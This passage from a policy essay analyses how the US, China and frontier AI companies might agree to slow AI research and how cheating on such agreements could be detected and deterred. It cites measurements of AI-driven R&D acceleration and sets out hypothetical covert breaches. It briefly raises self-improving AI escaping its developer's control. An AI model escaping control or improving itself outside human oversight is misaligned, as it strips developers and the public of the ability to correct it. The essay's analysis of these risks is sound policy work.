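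Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Nuclear testing offers a precedent for each outcome. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests, but the United States kept testing, and he gave up after about 18 months. Kennedy's offer required a smaller sacrifice than Gorbachev's, since both sides could go on testing underground, and it followed five years of talks. A pause in AI research would require a larger sacrifice than Kennedy's offer and start with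 much less groundwork.

The last option is for the United States to slow down alone, without counting on a treaty. This is the fastest route and needs no inspectors in China. It depends heavily on d being large, on export controls holding, and on American companies not hiding their progress. It cannot last many years unless Chinese companies depend almost entirely on American work.

A reversible domestic limit seems the best place to start, because it could begin while diplomats were still negotiating. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening or loosening such a limit according to what China does. To do this, American officials would need to know how fast China is developing AI now, but the models that Chinese companies release show only how fast they were moving some months earlier.

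## What changes as AI nears self-improvement

Measuring how fast a company is developing AI is hard, even with access to its offices and data. In 2026 Anthropic let METR try, while Google assessed itself. The two assessments reached different answers, partly because they measured different things. The more AI speeds up AI research, the more a party to a restraint agreement could gain from a few months of cheating.

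### How much AI speeds up AI research

The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure but doesn't show much about how fast research moves. Claude writes most of Anthropic's internal code, but researchers also choose experiments, wait for results and work out what they mean. Kwa, a METR researcher who has tried to estimate from Anthropic's figures how much AI helps its staff, points out that faster coding has a limited effect if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If the rest takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double their output.

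Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and considered the survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Experiments measure ability on a single task. Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%, according to IFP. But somebody had already chosen the problem and a way to score it. IFP finds the evidence less clear on research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

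The most thorough attempt to measure a whole company's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

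Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

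Released models alone suggest less acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that they could be read as a steady trend with one jump, at Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A rival judging Anthropic only by its products would therefore have underestimated its speed. According to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, but in November Epoch reported that Anthropic's newest model had scored above the earlier trend.

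In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some of it. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

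Both statements could be true. AI can do much of the work without raising the overall pace, for instance if the remaining research is getting harder. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but a company can ship products quickly without its best model improving any faster. Google also has different incentives in the two settings, since admitting to acceleration in a safety report could bring stricter controls, while claiming it in an interview could impress customers and recruits.

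Forecasts of automated AI research vary more than measurements of it. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032, according to IFP. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants considered both rapid acceleration and the view that AI is an ordinary extension of existing research tools.

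Developers might also pass a threshold without agreeing that they had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An agreement that takes effect only at the self-improvement threshold could therefore start too late.

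### A larger prize and less time to catch a cheat

In the earlier deterrence test, if L stays at 300 and the gain from cheating, G, rises from 100 to 900, the required chance of timely detection, q, rises from 25% to 75%.

G could grow that much for both companies and states. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the power AI confers and the speed of its progress could allow a range of dangerous actors to seize power by surprise. A company that reached self-improving AI first could win most of the market for AI, but its government could tax, regulate or confiscate what it won. A state has no higher authority that could do the same, so its G may grow more than a company's.

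G would grow less if progress stayed gradual. IFP notes that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, and that a shortage of data could slow that growth. AI might also keep improving at mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but improve less at messier work. If so, a few months of cheating would gain a few months' lead, much as it would now.

Faster research also gives inspectors less time to detect a breach. Suppose a party that breaks the agreement needs a lead of six months of progress before its paused rivals can no longer catch up, and inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding the breach.

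| Research speed during the breach | Time needed | Chance of catching it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 74% |
| 2 times | 3 months | 49% |
| 4 times | 6 weeks | 28% |
| 10 times | 18 days | 13% |

At G = 100, inspectors could deter cheating even if research moved at four times its normal speed. They would narrowly fail to deter it at G = 900, even with research at normal speed. Inspectors could make up some of the difference by checking more often as research sped up, but only if they could measure its speed.

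A penalty must also arrive within that time. The NSA's informal requests seem to work much faster than the European Commission's formal procedures. A rival state could impose tariffs quickly, but a country with much better AI might be able to withstand them. If that cut L from 300 to 100, the required q at G = 900 would rise to 90%.

### Fewer chips and fewer people

Better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed to cheat. RAND researchers estimated a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents now would need about 33,000 in a year. If AI doubled the speed of that progress, the run would need only about 11,000, and a state could hide a site of that size much more easily. This would help a company less, because it can already cheat inside a known data centre.

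Chips could still limit a covert project, because both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments run on them. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. But METR was studying Anthropic, one of the world's best-supplied developers, and a covert project might run short of chips much sooner.

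Automation also reduces the number of people who have to keep a secret. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 insiders would leak within three months was about 22%. With 50 equally talkative insiders, it would be about 1%. Companies may gain more from this than states, which already have harsher ways to keep people quiet.

That day has probably not arrived, given how many of Google's code changes still involve people. Even then, technicians would still have to repair the machines. AI agents may leave detailed logs, which could help an evaluator with access to them, unless the company altered the logs first.

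### Why companies might become harder to contain

The case for worrying more about companies rests on four premises, each with a reply:

- A frontier developer already has the chips, models and staff it needs, so it can start cheating without building or buying anything. Embedded evaluators could look inside, however, and a company cannot refuse them on grounds of national sovereignty.
- It could secure its lead before a regulator had finished asking questions. That is a serious problem for fines, but less so for emergency orders. A government that knew about the breach could shut down a data centre the same day if the law allowed it.
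- It could gain more than any fine would cost, especially as a judgment-proof company can lose only what it has. But a government could also imprison executives and confiscate the model, which would reduce the gain itself.
- Its government might decide not to punish it, because the secret model would be too useful to give up.

The last premise is the hardest to answer. Officials who discovered that an American company had broken the agreement might worry more about China than about the agreement, and decide to use the model the company had built. The company's cheating would then succeed because its own government wanted the result. This is less likely if the law requires officials to destroy or lock away a forbidden model, but a legislature could change that law in a crisis.

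### Why states might become harder to contain

A state can hide both its buildings and its people, and no police force can search them without its permission. As cheating requires less computing power, more of the sites a state could hide become large enough to cheat with. The strongest counterargument is that its rivals' chips improve too. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project using smuggled chips to fall behind projects run openly, but that offers little reassurance if the open projects have paused.

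A state may also fear a larger loss than a company does. In the earlier formula for fear, with G = 900, L = 300 and a 20% chance that a rival is secretly cheating, a loss of 1,500 from falling behind raises the required q to 100%. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might cheat no matter how good the inspections were. Better verification could still ease that fear, as long as each government believed the results.

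The main penalty for breaking an agreement between states is retaliation by the others, who may hesitate to retaliate against a country that is pulling ahead. But they can resume their own research. If chips remain a bottleneck, a small covert project could soon be caught by a rival with many more chips, which makes cheating less attractive. If a small project's AI could improve itself rapidly on few chips, the threat of resumed research would deter cheating much less.

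### Three hypothetical breaches

**One of four American companies cheats.** Four developers agree, under a law that permits such agreements, to stop using AI to improve their next models. One secretly continues in an existing data centre and labels the work as safety research. Its electricity use and chip orders look normal. If embedded evaluators checked its records every month, with a 30% chance of spotting the mislabelled work each time, they would have a 66% chance of catching it within three months. That would be enough to deter it at G = 100 but not at G = 900. Checking every two weeks would raise the chance to 88%, if each check were equally good and independent. In practice, an evaluator who accepts the label once may keep accepting it.

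American officials could act on the evaluators' findings. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe two bills in Congress that would give officials more information about models kept inside companies. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports of internal models that show, without being prompted, that they can materially accelerate AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

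**A state runs a covert project.** Suppose China and the United States agree to the same limit, but China secretly continues development in a tunnel with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could divert. American evaluators would have no access to the tunnel, so the United States would depend on satellites, chip records and spies. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese developers, including their executives and computer systems, partly to learn when someone is breaking a commitment.

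Finding the tunnel would not stop the work. The United States could impose sanctions, attack the site or resume its own research. Resuming is the most believable threat, and it might deter China if China needed a year to gain a useful lead with so few chips. If China needed only a few weeks, the United States might learn about the project too late.

**A state helps its own company cheat.** In this scenario, Washington signs the agreement but secretly tells one American developer to continue for national defence. It classifies the project, gives the staff security clearances and replaces the independent evaluators with officials. The company already has the data centre, so Chinese satellites detect nothing new. As in any secret state programme, an employee could lawfully report the breach only to the government that arranged it. The two bills in Congress would not help, because reports made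 under them would go to the same government.

This breach combines a company's hidden workload with a state's secrecy, so it may be the hardest of the three to contain. Even so, other American developers might hear of the favoured company's work and demand the same permission, and China might notice when the independent evaluators left. China could help one of its own developers in the same way, and would have fewer independent outsiders to remove.

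A treaty would need checks inside commercial data centres, and both governments would have to trust those checks. Fist and colleagues say that no AI verification technology is mature yet, and that by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

### If a government takes over a developer

A government might go further and take over a frontier developer, or merge several into one national project. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI may eventually resemble weaponisable nuclear materials and need stricter rules than aircraft or cars. He doesn't propose a takeover, and he warns that governments could use powerful AI to entrench themselves. But nuclear materials offer a precedent for government control, since Congress gave the American government a monopoly over them in 1946.

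A president could not seize a company at will. When Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. But Congress could authorise a takeover of an AI developer, and officials could gain much of the same control through contracts, secrecy orders and security clearances.

A government takeover of AI companies could make a pause easier to arrange. The government could stop the work on its own, without the antitrust exemption or investors' approval that competing companies would need to stop together. The rival government would also have only one organisation to negotiate over. But the project could then use public money and classify its work, and employees would have fewer places to report a breach of the agreement.

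China would probably see a US government takeover of AI development as preparation for a race between states, and the United States would see a Chinese takeover the same way. Pooling American computing power would extend the US lead, giving the United States more room to slow down but China more reason to fear that lead. Axios reports that the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks to avoid falling behind.

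An agreement between companies should specify what happens if a government takes control of one of them. Otherwise the government could claim that it had never promised anything. Even if the obligations passed to the government, its courts might refuse to enforce them, so the other companies would need their own governments' help.

### How fear of losing control changes the calculation

Self-improving AI might escape its developer's control, so a party tempted to cheat has more reason to fear catastrophe. That fear lowers G, as in the earlier deterrence example. According to Axios, OpenAI employee Leo Gao compared the "intelligence explosion" that self-improvement could cause to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

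Suppose a party values the prize at 900 but thinks a secret project has a 30% chance of going out of control and doing it 2,000 in harm. The expected harm is 600, so G falls to 300 and the required q falls from 75% to 50%. If the party put the chance at 45%, G would fall to zero and it would need no policing. More evidence of danger could therefore reduce the need for inspections, for companies and states alike.

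The danger of self-improving AI deters cheating on an agreement only if the people deciding whether to cheat think their own project is dangerous. According to Jacob Coxon, many of Anthropic's staff keep racing because they trust their company more than its rivals. Leaders of a national project could reason the same way and conclude that the danger gives them more reason to finish first.
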